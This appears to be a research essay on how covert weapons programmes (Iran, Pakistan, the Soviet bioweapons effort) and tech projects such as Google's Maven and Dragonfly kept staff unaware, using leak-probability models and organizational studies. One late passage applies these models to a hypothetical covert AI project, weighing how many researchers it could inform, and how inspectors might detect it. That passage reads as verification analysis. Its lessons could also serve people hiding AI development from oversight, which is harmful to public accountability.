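### Did the programme stop in 2003?

In November 2007 the American intelligence agencies published an assessment that judged with high confidence that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program", and with moderate confidence that Tehran had not restarted it by the middle of 2007. Albright and colleagues call both judgments wrong. They believe Iran reorganized the programme into a smaller, more dispersed effort and never fully stopped it. They add that Britain, France, Germany and Israel believed this at the time.

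The archive strengthens their case for 2003. If the documents are authentic, the people in charge of the warhead project planned to keep their staff and continue, and the planning document gave the covert part the job of completing the existing timetable for building weapons. The case is weaker for later years, because a plan from the autumn of 2003 cannot show what happened in 2007, and the papers the institute used for the later period are fewer and less explicit. The institute wrote in 2018 that there was no evidence of a full halt "even up to today". Such evidence would have been very hard for Iran to supply, since a university physics department looks much the same whether or not it has stopped helping a weapons programme.

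Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a programme. If it means a coordinated effort to build a bomb, the IAEA's findings are closer to the American judgment. If it includes keeping the specialists employed, the records safe and the same man in charge, Iran seems to have kept a programme going for years. Much of that could happen openly in universities, so a foreign intelligence service might see it and still not know whether Iran intended to build a weapon.

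The war of June 2025 damaged this arrangement. Israel destroyed a copy of the archive in what was apparently SPND's headquarters, and during the fighting it used social media to warn a much larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. Iranian officials answered that hundreds of others could replace the dead. In October 2025 Mahmoud Reza Aghamiri, president of Shahid Beheshti University, told an interviewer that Iran could build a bomb and that the idea had crossed the minds of all its scientists, according to the Long War Journal's *Iran threatens nuclear weaponization ambitions*. A few days earlier Ali Shamkhani, who was defence minister in the 1990s, had said that he would build a bomb if he could go back in time.

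These statements show that the subject has become easier to discuss in public, but they are not evidence that SPND has resumed weapons work or that its university contracts now support that work. They may still make it harder to recruit under a civilian cover. A student who receives an offer from an obscure physics institute in Tehran now has a strong personal reason to find out who is behind it.

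## Intelligence files and national histories: Pakistan's research laboratories

Pakistan's cover was meant mainly to deceive foreign suppliers and governments. Iran's planners wanted tasks they could pass off as innocent, even to some of the people doing them. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its leaders had less reason to deceive their own scientists. Many of those scientists knew or guessed they were helping to build a bomb, and most of those who have left accounts approved of it.

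The fullest history is *Eating Grass* (2012) by Feroz Hassan Khan, who spent the last decade of his army career in the nuclear programme, including a period as a director in the secretariat of Pakistan's nuclear command. The book relies largely on interviews with retired scientists, officers and politicians.

### The open civilian base

Pakistan set up its Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC) in the mid-1950s in response to Atoms for Peace, an American programme that offered other countries reactors, fuel and training for civilian use. Pakistan had very few nuclear scientists. In 1957 the commission opened a small training laboratory in a shed in Karachi, and it sent its best people abroad. Leslie (2015), in *Pakistan's nuclear Taj Mahal*, counts 70 Pakistanis in training at American government laboratories by 1961, and as many again at places such as Harwell in Britain and Chalk River in Canada.

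Many of them came home to the Pakistan Institute of Nuclear Science and Technology (PINSTECH) at Nilore, near Islamabad. Its small research reactor started up in December 1965, and international inspectors had the right to check the fuel. The American architect Edward Durell Stone gave the reactor a decorated dome and planned a museum with a window onto it. The commission published a list of its scientists and engineers every year.

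Nobody seems to have designed PINSTECH as a cover. Unlike Biopreparat, it was an ordinary civilian institute for about six years before the government decided to build a bomb. People who joined in the 1960s had taken civilian jobs, whatever they hoped the institute might do later.

### The meeting at Multan

In December 1971 Pakistan lost a war with India and, with it, the eastern half of the country. The following month the new president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, summoned the leading scientists to a meeting in Multan, which Farhatullah Babar describes in a book excerpt that Dawn published in January 2026. The scientists did not know the purpose beforehand, and some travelled to the wrong city. Bhutto spoke of the national humiliation and asked whether they could meet India's nuclear challenge. He held up three fingers to show how many years he would allow, and they shouted, "Yes, yes."

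Ishrat Usmani, the commission's chairman, told the meeting that Pakistan had no metallurgists and no steel industry. Bhutto immediately replaced him with Munir Ahmad Khan, a nuclear engineer at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Babar later became the commission's information director under Munir Khan, so he has a reason to make the occasion sound inspiring. But Pervez Hoodbhoy, a physicist who campaigns against nuclear weapons, heard much the same from a scientist who was there. In Newsweek Pakistan he reports that the scientists tried to outbid one another as if at an auction. Hoodbhoy has no motive to exaggerate their enthusiasm, which was probably real, although it would have been difficult to object in the tent with the president on the platform.

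It is less clear whether Usmani objected on principle. Leslie says Bhutto thought he was a "conscientious objector", but Babar says Usmani whispered to a colleague that he could object to a nuclear weapon on moral grounds but would not, and that he was only trying to be realistic. Either way, everyone present saw the chairman express doubt and lose his job.

### From training institute to "bomb factory"

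PINSTECH was a poor place to make a bomb, because its builders had not planned it for secret work and its reactor was too small. It contributed mainly by training scientists. In the 1970s it had about 350 in training, and many of its graduates went on to staff nuclear facilities across the country. Some of the younger ones formed an Association of Nuclear Engineers for a Nuclear Pakistan. The institute stayed formally unclassified, while a more sensitive plant was built at a discreet distance from the main buildings.

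Local people were using the nickname "Nilore bomb factory" before the institute began weapons work. At Multan, a young engineer named Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood told Bhutto that they already used it for the nearby bus stop, and complained that the institute was doing nothing to deserve it. Taxi drivers also called the institute by this name, which Leslie treats as a sign of an open secret. But a foreign analyst who relied on the nickname in 1971 would have concluded that weapons work was under way a few years before it began.

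The commission's behaviour was a better clue. At some point it stopped publishing its annual staff list and classified both the names and their number. PINSTECH had been a showcase of peaceful research, but after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, it painted its gleaming buildings olive drab for fear of an Indian attack and came to look like a military base.

### An airport workshop and an engineering laboratory

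In October 1974 the commission started a secret project to enrich uranium, a process that can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. It took over some decaying barracks beside Islamabad's airport and called them the Airport Development Workshop. Technicians lived in a hostel there, practically in quarantine. According to *Eating Grass*, the scientists, engineers and technicians who trained there did not know what the training was for.

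This is the clearest Pakistani case of unwitting staff, though they cannot have remained unaware for long. Several of the trainees, including the engineer Javed Mirza, became the core of the enrichment programme, which was testing its first machines by June 1976. The commission seems to have withheld the purpose of the work only while people were learning general skills, and nobody could have done the next stage without being told.

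By then A.Q. Khan had joined the project. He was a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch company involved in enrichment and had copied its designs for Pakistan. Khan quarrelled with Mahmood, who ran the project, and in July 1976 the government put Khan in charge, reporting directly to the prime minister's office. The project also got a new name, Engineering Research Laboratories, which could have belonged to almost any technical employer.

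The main plant was at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Security officers later complained that the site was too close to the Indian border, but it was also close to the government and to the scientists in the capital, whom the project badly wanted to recruit. Army engineers acquired the land as if for a garrison. The army created two organizations with ordinary-sounding names: a Civil Works Organization to supply construction and technical support, using soldiers from its engineering and signals corps, and a Special Works Organization to build the nuclear test sites in Baluchistan.

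The laboratory at Kahuta kept its bland name for five years. In May 1981 the military ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, visited and was so delighted that he renamed it Khan Research Laboratories after its director, A.Q. Khan. In January 1984 Khan told an Urdu magazine that Pakistan could enrich uranium to weapons grade, and two daily newspapers soon repeated the claim. After that, an employee could have learned the laboratory's purpose from the press.

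### How the laboratories found their staff

At first most of the scientists came from the commission. Mahmood insisted on interviewing and choosing new employees alone, which many staff regarded as nepotism. Then Munir Khan stopped sending people to the rival laboratory because he thought the enrichment project was a waste of money, and A.Q. Khan had to hire his own staff.

He tried to recruit dozens of expatriates for a "project of national importance", including Aziz Khan, an engineer in Canada. The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb* draws on letters the two men exchanged in 1978 and 1979. Aziz Khan turned down the job but agreed to send scientific literature and to spend his holidays training young engineers at the laboratory. The letters are full of clumsy code, such as "ducks from Russia" for a foreign delivery and food for supplies. They also reveal a good deal about the project's progress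 to someone who did not work there. In 1980 the Canadian authorities arrested Aziz Khan and took the letters, which eventually reached reporters. Telling a recruit so much may have been persuasive, but it left a written record in another country.

Recruits did not need to be specialists. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Dr. Abdul Qadeer Khan*, A.Q. Khan boasted that the people he hired "had never heard of a centrifuge", the spinning machine used for enrichment, though some had doctorates. Mirza recalled that the staff had to learn nearly everything on the job. A programme that hires general engineers and trains them itself can describe its vacancies honestly without revealing much.

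*Eating Grass* describes recruitment through transfers, interviews and personal approaches, but mentions no public advertisement for jobs at Kahuta. This is only weak evidence that none appeared, because someone with limited time to question a retired general is unlikely to ask about newspaper notices. The known methods fit a small scientific community in which the people hiring already knew most of the candidates or their professors.

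Religion also affected who could work in the programme. Parliament had declared the Ahmadi sect non-Muslim in 1974, and members of minorities were not supposed to work in classified programmes. In the late 1970s investigators looked into whether Mahmood, Munir Khan and another senior scientist were secretly Ahmadis, and cleared them. Under Zia, the authorities removed confirmed Ahmadis from the programme and sidelined suspected ones. The workforce therefore appeared united partly because the state had excluded some people from it.

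### Universities as suppliers and as cover

Around September 1972, Abdus Salam asked his former student Riazuddin to lead the theoretical work on the bomb. Salam, an Ahmadi physicist who later won the Nobel Prize, was the president's chief scientific adviser. Riazuddin taught at the University of Islamabad, now Quaid-i-Azam University, and started with a handful of colleagues there.

Hoodbhoy was then a junior member of the same faculty. He recalls that he and others were "dimly aware that something big was going on" and knew that the university was a front for buying banned equipment. The whole truth took decades to come out. So the university provided cover mainly from foreign sellers, and its own lecturers could see part of what was happening. Hoodbhoy does not say how much equipment the university bought, and the claim rests on his word.

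Over time the universities became a more important source of staff. In 2009 some of Hoodbhoy's physics students could still expect to go on to oversee the country's nuclear weapons, according to Physics Today's *The global risks of Pakistan’s A-bomb* (2009). They knew his views and thought him "on the wrong side". These accounts show no sign that calculations were outsourced to students, as was suspected in Iran.

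A.Q. Khan claimed to have produced about 1,200 scientists and engineers, according to The Friday Times' *Abdul Qadeer Khan the sinner and the saint*. But at every other defence research and production unit the article's writer visited, people complained of a lack of qualified staff. The number may have been a boast, but it is also possible that his laboratories at Kahuta had hired the people the other units wanted.

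### Whom the cover was meant to deceive

The laboratories bought equipment from hundreds of companies in at least twenty countries, often through scientists and officers posted abroad as diplomats. Much of the equipment had ordinary industrial uses, and some sellers had no idea where it was going, but others understood. Executives at one West German firm replied, "We know exactly what you want," when a Pakistani scientist described what he needed.

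The purchases helped expose the programme. In 1978 a British member of parliament asked why a company in Britain was selling Pakistan the same equipment Britain used for its own enrichment, and the shipments soon stopped. A.Q. Khan complained to Aziz Khan that a German supplier had tipped off a politician after losing an order. If he was right, that supplier did more damage to the cover than any known employee.

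Pakistan repeatedly denied its nuclear weapons work. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reported that in 1979, when unidentified men beat up a foreign ambassador and his aide, Pakistan was claiming that A.Q. Khan did not exist. Three years later, Zia assured President Reagan that Pakistan was not building a bomb. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that American officials had evidence he was lying, but they needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

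The CIA's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1985) is a research paper on the programme's personnel and organizations. The version released in 1999 is 13 pages long, and censors removed much of the text. They left some information about the Atomic Energy Commission, including the status and purpose of its major projects, but withheld all details of Khan Research Laboratories and the centrifuge programme.

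The paper therefore shows that the CIA knew which civilian bodies were involved, but it does not show what the CIA knew about hiring at Kahuta. The missing passages could contain a staff list or only guesses. The paper describes the programme's managers as a "well-educated committed cadre". This is useful evidence that the scientists approved of their work, because the CIA had no reason to flatter them. But the phrase describes only the managers, and the analysts may have inferred their commitment from the programme's results.

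Pakistan still benefited from its denials. Until 1990, American presidents kept certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device, which allowed aid to continue. When a former Pakistani army chief boasted about the programme in the 1990s, Munir Khan objected that this amounted to saying Pakistan had made a fool of the American president.

### Did the staff really consent?

Pakistani officials barred interviews with serving scientists for *Eating Grass*, allowed retired ones to talk only if they volunteered, and checked the questionnaires for sensitive matter. An engineer who was ashamed of the work, or felt tricked into it, would have been unlikely to volunteer. The book acknowledges many of the difficulties in its research, including slanted accounts from the two rival laboratories and a division of knowledge so strict that perhaps nobody saw the whole programme.

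The rivals disagree bitterly about who deserves the credit, but they agree that the staff were patriotic. This is weaker evidence than agreement between rivals usually is, because both laboratories benefit from the same patriotic story. In *The road to Pakistan’s uranium enrichment*, A.Q. Khan praises "the determination and patriotism of the staff" and also dates his decision to stay in Pakistan to December 1976, five months after he took charge of the project.

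Another problem is that Feroz Hassan Khan interviewed the scientists after the 1998 tests, when they had become national heroes. Zia Mian (2012), a physicist critical of the bomb, argues that the state promoted nuclear nationalism after those tests as a basis for national identity. Some of the scientists may have remembered more conviction than they felt in a hot barracks in 1975.

The critics do not claim that the government tricked scientists into building a bomb. Mian objects that the country neglected its people's basic needs. Hoodbhoy, who in 2013 was in his fortieth year as a professor at the state university, confirms that colleagues knew something was going on and adds that some physicists who knew about the work gradually dropped out. Riazuddin's twin brother, also a distinguished physicist, was not interested. These refusals are the best evidence that scientists had a real choice,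 at least those at universities in the 1970s.

This tolerance had limits. In 2007 Riazuddin, by then head of a physics centre on the campus, opposed the purchase of an expensive accelerator that he considered useless. According to Hoodbhoy, the nuclear establishment sent nearly 150 technical staff to a meeting to insult him and Riazuddin, and Riazuddin lost his job.

Scientists had other motives besides patriotism. Gaurav Kampani, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, lists professional excellence, national glory and money. Hoodbhoy points out that defence work brought scientists importance and influence. Riazuddin also hoped that the bomb would bring advanced technology to the rest of the country, but was disappointed. The managers did not need to know which of these reasons led a scientist to approve of the programme.

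The physicists who dropped out do not seem to have exposed the programme, and Aziz Khan declined a job but helped anyway. Someone who sympathizes with the aim may keep quiet even after refusing to take part, so general approval protected the secret among people the programme did not employ. But nobody outside the CIA can rule out that its deleted pages conceal a source inside Kahuta. These accounts also include little about the guards, welders and drivers, who may have guessed the purpose without anyone asking whether they agreed with it.

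The senior staff knew enough to give away a great deal. A.Q. Khan's laboratory had wide financial and organizational freedom, and its technology later reached Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistani officials said that scientists had probably acted for personal gain and without permission. Kampani concluded that neither this explanation nor the suspicion of official approval had been proven. If the officials were right, the scientists who sold the programme's secrets abroad were the same people it had not needed to deceive because they were loyal.

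## Models and organizational studies: how long staff can be kept unaware, and at what cost

Pakistan's managers could let many of their scientists know about the bomb because most of the scientists approved of it. Managers who cannot count on approval have to limit how many people know. A simple mathematical model gives a rough idea of the benefits of doing this, and studies of secret research suggest some of the drawbacks.

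### A model of leaks

Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has the same small chance, p, of revealing it in any one year. Suppose also that people leak independently of one another and that a single leak exposes everything. Over t years the expected number of leaks is Npt, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − exp(−Npt)

The term exp(−Npt) is the chance that nobody leaks. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a slightly more exact version to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. He replaced Np with 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one person leaks in a given year. The two versions give almost the same answer when leaks are rare.

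Grimes estimated p from three real scandals. The first was PRISM, a US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. In the second, the Tuskegee experiment, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis. In the third, the FBI's forensic laboratory kept using unsound methods for years after one of its scientists, Frederic Whitehurst, complained about them.

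| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per person per year (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

For each scandal, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, then solved for p. His arithmetic is correct. He used the lowest of the three values to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

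Biopreparat had some 30,000 employees, and Pasechnik defected about 15 years after its founding. If all 30,000 had known the secret and p was 4 in a million, the chance of exposure in that time would have been about 83 per cent. With only 500 informed people, it would have been about 3 per cent. On these figures, keeping most of the staff unaware greatly reduces the risk of exposure. Grimes calculates that, at his rate, at most 838 people can share a secret for 15 years while keeping the chance of exposure within 5 per cent.

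But the figure of 3 per cent is almost certainly too low, because Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff as knowing about PRISM, although he says that far fewer probably did. If only 1,000 people knew, each was about 30 times as likely to leak as his estimate implies, and 500 such people would have a 60 per cent chance of exposing a secret within 15 years. At the FBI rate, the chance would be 84 per cent. Informing only a sixtieth of the staff still cuts the expected number of leaks by informed people to a sixtieth, whatever p is, but if p is high enough, the remaining leaks would be enough to expose the secret.

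Grimes's original formula mishandled changes over time in the number of people who know a secret. It implied that the chance of the secret having been exposed could fall as conspirators died, which is impossible. A *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this by adding up the risk over time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the corrected formula with essentially the same p.

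The correction makes no difference when N is constant, but N is seldom constant in a real organization, because people who leave still know the secret. If 500 jobs require knowledge of the secret and 50 of the people in them are replaced each year, 1,250 people will know it after 15 years. At Grimes's rate, this growth raises the chance of exposure over the 15 years from 3 to 5 per cent.

### Clues from people who do not know

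Grimes counts only people who know the secret, but none of the three people who exposed the scandals he studied had taken part in the wrongdoing. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) takes this point from an earlier critic, Dentith. Snowden and Whitehurst discovered what others were doing. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee experiment, heard about it through his job at the Public Health Service. Hagen adds that all three worked in or for the institution concerned, which made them more likely to find out than a stranger.

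Unwitting employees can also give something away without ever finding out what it means. A second term in the formula allows for this. Let U be the number of unwitting staff, and q the chance that one of them, in a given year, reveals a clue from which an outsider works out the secret. The chance of exposure becomes:

1 − exp(−(Np + Uq)t)

In an organization with 500 informed and 29,500 unwitting employees, the two groups are equally likely to expose the secret if each unwitting employee is one fifty-ninth as likely to do so as each informed one. If each unwitting employee is a tenth as likely, including them raises the chance of exposure over 15 years from 3 to 19 per cent.

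None of Grimes's scandals gives a value for q. It may well be tiny, to judge by how long Crypto AG kept its secret.

The formula also treats each clue as decisive, but an outsider usually needs several to draw a conclusion. It therefore overstates the risk from unwitting staff in the early years. That risk grows later, but only if someone collects the clues. An inspector who interviews fifty employees can do that much more easily than fifty friends who each hear one odd story.

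### Problems with the numbers

How likely a person is to leak depends on what they would lose and gain by it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* borrows the philosopher Charles Pigden's term "defectible" for a conspiracy whose members would lose little and gain a lot by defecting. Grimes also accepts that p must vary with how deeply people are invested in the secret. p can also change during one person's career. Popov had doubts by 1979 but left only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Averaging his risk of leaking over the years between would hide that nearly all of it came at the end.

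People also don't leak independently of one another. Jan Lourens told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission about Project Coast partly because he expected the secret to come out anyway. Fear also affects everyone in an organization at once. If half of all cover organizations frightened their staff so much that nobody ever leaked, while people in the other half leaked at twice Grimes's rate, the average rate would be the same. But with 30,000 informed people in each organization, the share of organizations exposed within 15 years would fall from 83 to 49 per cent.

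A leak does not always expose a secret, either. Hagen points out that the AT&T technician Mark Klein described NSA surveillance in 2006, and that the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also came forward before Snowden, but they had little effect. Snowden succeeded because he brought proof. Buxtun likewise tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before anyone took notice, even though doctors had been publishing its results in medical journals all along. Compartmentalization therefore also protects a secret because an employee who learns the truth may have no documents to prove it.

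Grimes also used only secrets that came out, which tends to make p too high, and counted whole institutions, which makes it too low. He thinks the second error is larger, but there is no way to check. Even if his model is right, a single exposure is weak evidence of the underlying rate. With a leak rate a tenth as high, PRISM would still have had a 7 per cent chance of coming out within six years. Hagen's broader aim is to stop people from dismissing conspiracy theories as a class, but these criticisms of the estimate hold whether or not one shares that aim.

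Grimes deliberately leaves out discovery by outsiders, who may notice a suspicious purchase or an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk. If such events expose a programme at a rate of 5 per cent a year, the chance of exposure over 15 years is 54 per cent, even if only 500 people are informed and the rest of the staff give away no clues. Informing only 50 people would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Managers who have already limited the secret to a small group may therefore gain more from careful purchasing than from telling even fewer people.

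So the model is useful for comparing ways of organizing the same programme, but not for predicting how long a particular one will last.

### How secrecy slowed the Soviet programme

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The book compares the Soviet and American programmes with those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. She concludes that expertise was the main obstacle for all of them, and that materials and equipment were much easier to get. Much of this expertise is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people cannot fully write down and usually learn by working beside someone who has it.

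The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* gives an example from laser research. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire quality that Western colleagues thought too good to be true. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the method. The sapphire hung from a thread greased with oil from human skin, where others used animal fat. Even after seeing this, the British scientists needed about a year to match the results.

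Weapons programmes faced the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Vector's first scientists came from nearby Novosibirsk and were excellent virologists, but they had never worked on weapons. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, they needed about five years to learn how, even with experienced teachers from another Soviet facility. Veterans of the American programme, which began without such teachers, told her that it had needed about two decades. She also cites research suggesting that a civilian physicist needs five to ten years to become a nuclear weapons physicist.

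A secret programme can therefore hire able people openly, but they will not already know how to do the secret work. Someone has to train them, and the trainers will usually know what the training is for. Biopreparat had people who knew the work from the beginning because it took over staff from an existing military bureau.

Compartmentalization makes this kind of learning harder. A scientist who is stuck may not know that someone in another department has solved the same problem, or even that the department exists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that the Soviet authorities chose not to directly link parts of the programme, so that individuals would know less about the whole. The programme then had serious trouble moving work from the laboratory to large-scale production, a step that depends on close contact between laboratory and production staff.

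Secrecy also affects who gets the senior jobs. Managers of a covert programme want people who will not defect, and the most loyal candidate is often not the most competent. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that in Iraq, loyalists replaced more capable scientists. Her South African example is a dentist, evidently Wynand Swanepoel of Project Coast, who ran one of the facilities. She adds that managers who lack the skills for their jobs may increase the secrecy around them to hide their failures.

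It is hard to tell how much of the Soviet programme's trouble came from secrecy, because an open Soviet institute would have had most of the same problems. In a roundtable on the book, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) list secrecy alongside rigid central planning, shortages and political interference. Together these led staff to focus on following the correct procedures and sometimes to fake results.

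The comparison with the United States does not show how much difference secrecy made either. The American programme ended before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, so it had no treaty violation to hide. It still achieved far less than the Soviet one, because of poor coordination, repeated reorganizations and low priority. The Soviet Union also spent far more, about $35 billion against $700 million by the book's figures. Secrecy made the Soviet programme less efficient, but the programme still produced weapons in enormous quantities.

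Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewer also objected that a better-run organization might suffer less from the same amount of secrecy, since most governments and groups that have sought biological weapons were dictatorships or cults, which tend to manage research badly anyway. She replied that covert programmes still have to put loyalty first, and that most of them had started without the right expertise. Her answer is reasonable, but her cases include no well-managed covert programme, so they cannot show whether better management would reduce the harm from secrecy.

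### How secrecy can get a risky idea tested

Most research finds that openness helps organizations innovate, yet secretive American agencies produced some radical inventions, including the reconnaissance satellite. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) explain this with a principal–agent model, in which a manager (the principal) has authority over a researcher in a government agency (the agent), who does the work.

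The researcher has a risky idea and can ask the manager for permission to test it, test it secretly or drop it. Testing does political harm, because the work may look wasteful or cause a scandal. Using the invention does further political harm. Whichever of the two authorizes a step suffers the full harm from it, while the other suffers only a fraction. If a secret test succeeds, the researcher shows the result to the manager, who then decides whether to use the invention.

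To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a test costs 4 and has a 30 per cent chance of success. A successful invention is worth 20 to each of them and costs 10 to put to use. A person who did not authorize a step bears a fifth of its cost.

- A manager who approves the test pays 4 for a 30 per cent chance of gaining 10 (the 20 minus the cost of use). That chance is worth only 3, so the manager refuses.
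- A researcher who tests in secret also pays 4, but will bear only 2 of the later cost. A 30 per cent chance of gaining 18 is worth 5.4, so the researcher goes ahead.

The researcher and the manager want the same thing and face the same costs, but they decide differently because the researcher can leave most of the later cost to the manager. Ignorance reduces the manager's share of the cost of testing from 4 to 0.8 while leaving the chance of a useful invention, so managers in the model may choose not to monitor their staff even when monitoring is free and perfectly accurate.

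Joseph and Poznansky find that secrecy helps when testing an idea would do little political damage but nobody can predict whether the idea will work. It also helps when an idea is very promising but testing it would be scandalous.

Their example of the first situation is CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. The air force secretary, Donald Quarles, would not allow even a mock-up without his approval and refused to start serious development. Officers then planned to announce that the project had been cancelled in favour of a scientific satellite, and to restart it secretly under the CIA. But the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and American leaders changed their minds about satellites. Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after Sputnik as a separate case. An open project might well have won approval by then, so CORONA is better evidence that an open agency blocked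 the idea than that only a secret agency could have carried it out.

MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a method of mind control, is their example of the second. In 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, put the chemist Sidney Gottlieb in charge and exempted the project's money from normal financial controls. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge. After one man died, Dulles criticized Gottlieb in a letter, but the CIA did not widen its investigation to the rest of the programme. Gottlieb eventually concluded that the drugs and techniques were too unpredictable to be useful. Secrecy had allowed the agency to test a bad idea and do terrible harm to the people it experimented on.

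This fits the model, which predicts that agencies will reject a larger share of ideas after secret research than after open research. Joseph and Poznansky claim only that secrecy lets scientists try things a cautious manager would forbid, not that scientists work better in secret.

### When each result should hold

The researchers in Joseph and Poznansky's study know what they are doing and hide it from their superiors, whereas in a cover organization the people at the top usually know the purpose and hide it from those below. The scientists in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's study also had to work behind barriers that separated them from one another.

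Secrecy should therefore do the least harm to a small team whose members all know the aim and can talk freely to each other. It may even help if the main obstacle is a nervous superior and a quick test can show whether the idea works. It should do the most harm when several large groups with different skills have to pass work back and forth for years. A programme can be in both situations at different stages. Joseph and Poznansky note that even secretive agencies may share information more widely as a project progresses.

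A covert AI project would probably follow the same pattern. A few researchers in a commercial laboratory could test an idea in private without losing much. If the project then needed many teams to build and run a large system, its managers would have to tell more people its purpose or accept slower work. At Grimes's rate, informing 1,000 people beyond the first 500 raises the chance of exposure over 15 years from 3 to about 9 per cent, a risk the managers might accept for faster progress. At the FBI rate, even the original 500 are too many, and the managers cannot know in advance which rate applies to their own staff.

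They could avoid part of this choice by giving unwitting specialists self-contained problems like Lucia Steenkamp's, which they could discuss with colleagues and learn from. But somebody who understands both sides has to choose the problems and pass the results to the secret project. These go-betweens would be few and hard to replace, and any who defected could explain the whole arrangement. An inspector might find them by asking ordinary researchers who sets their questions and who reads their results.

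## Cases from technology companies: what staff have been kept from knowing

In late 2017 Google was working on two projects that most of its employees knew nothing about. It was helping the US Defense Department use AI to analyse drone footage in Project Maven, and building a censored search engine for China in Dragonfly. Neither project broke a treaty, and staff who talked about them risked only their jobs.

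### Project Maven

Google signed the Maven contract in September 2017, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The Pentagon wanted software that could label objects in drone video to help analysts pick out targets. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google tried to conceal the contract by going through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia.

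The secret lasted about five months. Around the end of February 2018, someone shared information about the project on an internal mailing list, and staff discussed it widely. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) made it public in Gizmodo on 6 March. An engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, also wrote about it on an internal blog, according to an account on the AI Now Institute's website. It is unclear how many employees knew before then.

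Google managers told staff that Maven was "only" a $9 million project. Leaks then showed that executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2019). According to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract and at least 12 resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Google also published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons.

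Google kept some ties to the work. Shortly before the contract ended, a senior executive wrote in an email that another company would take over and run some of the work on Google's standard cloud service. For the engineers who maintained that service, the company would have been one of many customers.

The people who knew least about Maven were online workers outside Google. In October 2017 Google sent images to CrowdFlower (later Figure Eight), a company that pays people online to do very short tasks. The workers marked buildings, trees and other objects so that Google's software could learn to recognize them. An account executive at Figure Eight told The Intercept (2019) that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. A former worker said that people usually got a reason for the task, such as helping machines to recognize a product, but did not learn who would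 receive the results. The company supplied similar labels to makers of driverless cars, so workers could not tell from images of buildings and trees who the labels were for.

This is the clearest example of people working on a military AI system without knowing it, and nobody had to invent a cover story. But drawing boxes around trees takes no special training, and the workers never met the client. A laboratory would find it much harder to keep a researcher from learning what the work was for over a whole year.

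### Dragonfly

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a few colleagues began discussing Dragonfly in 2016, and engineers started on a prototype early the next year. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) draws on four people who worked on the project, of whom only the engineer Yonatan Zunger gave his name. Managers told a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees about Dragonfly.

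Those few hundred people knew what they were building. The search engine would block phrases such as "human rights" and link searches to the user's phone number. Leaders kept the project secret from the rest of the company because they feared that internal opposition would slow the work. They often avoided taking notes at high-level meetings. Some staff heard that they could lose their jobs for discussing Dragonfly with colleagues outside the project. Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, also kept the project's teams apart, so even technical questions had to go through his staff. Zunger called this highly unusual, since people on a confidential Google project could normally talk freely to one another.

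Beaumont told the teams that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had said he wanted the company to return to China, but they were not allowed to raise the subject with him. After the project leaked, Brin told employees he had known nothing about it. Two people on the project suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's views to reassure them. The reporter who broke the story wrote in December 2018 that it was still unclear how much any director except Pichai had known (Gallagher (2018), in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*).

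The managers had the most trouble with the company's own reviewers. Google requires its legal, privacy and security teams to examine every new product, and in January 2017 it assigned the privacy review to Zunger. When Beaumont heard what the reviewers planned to check, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." The reviewers still wrote a critical report. Executives then met to discuss it without notifying Zunger or the security team.

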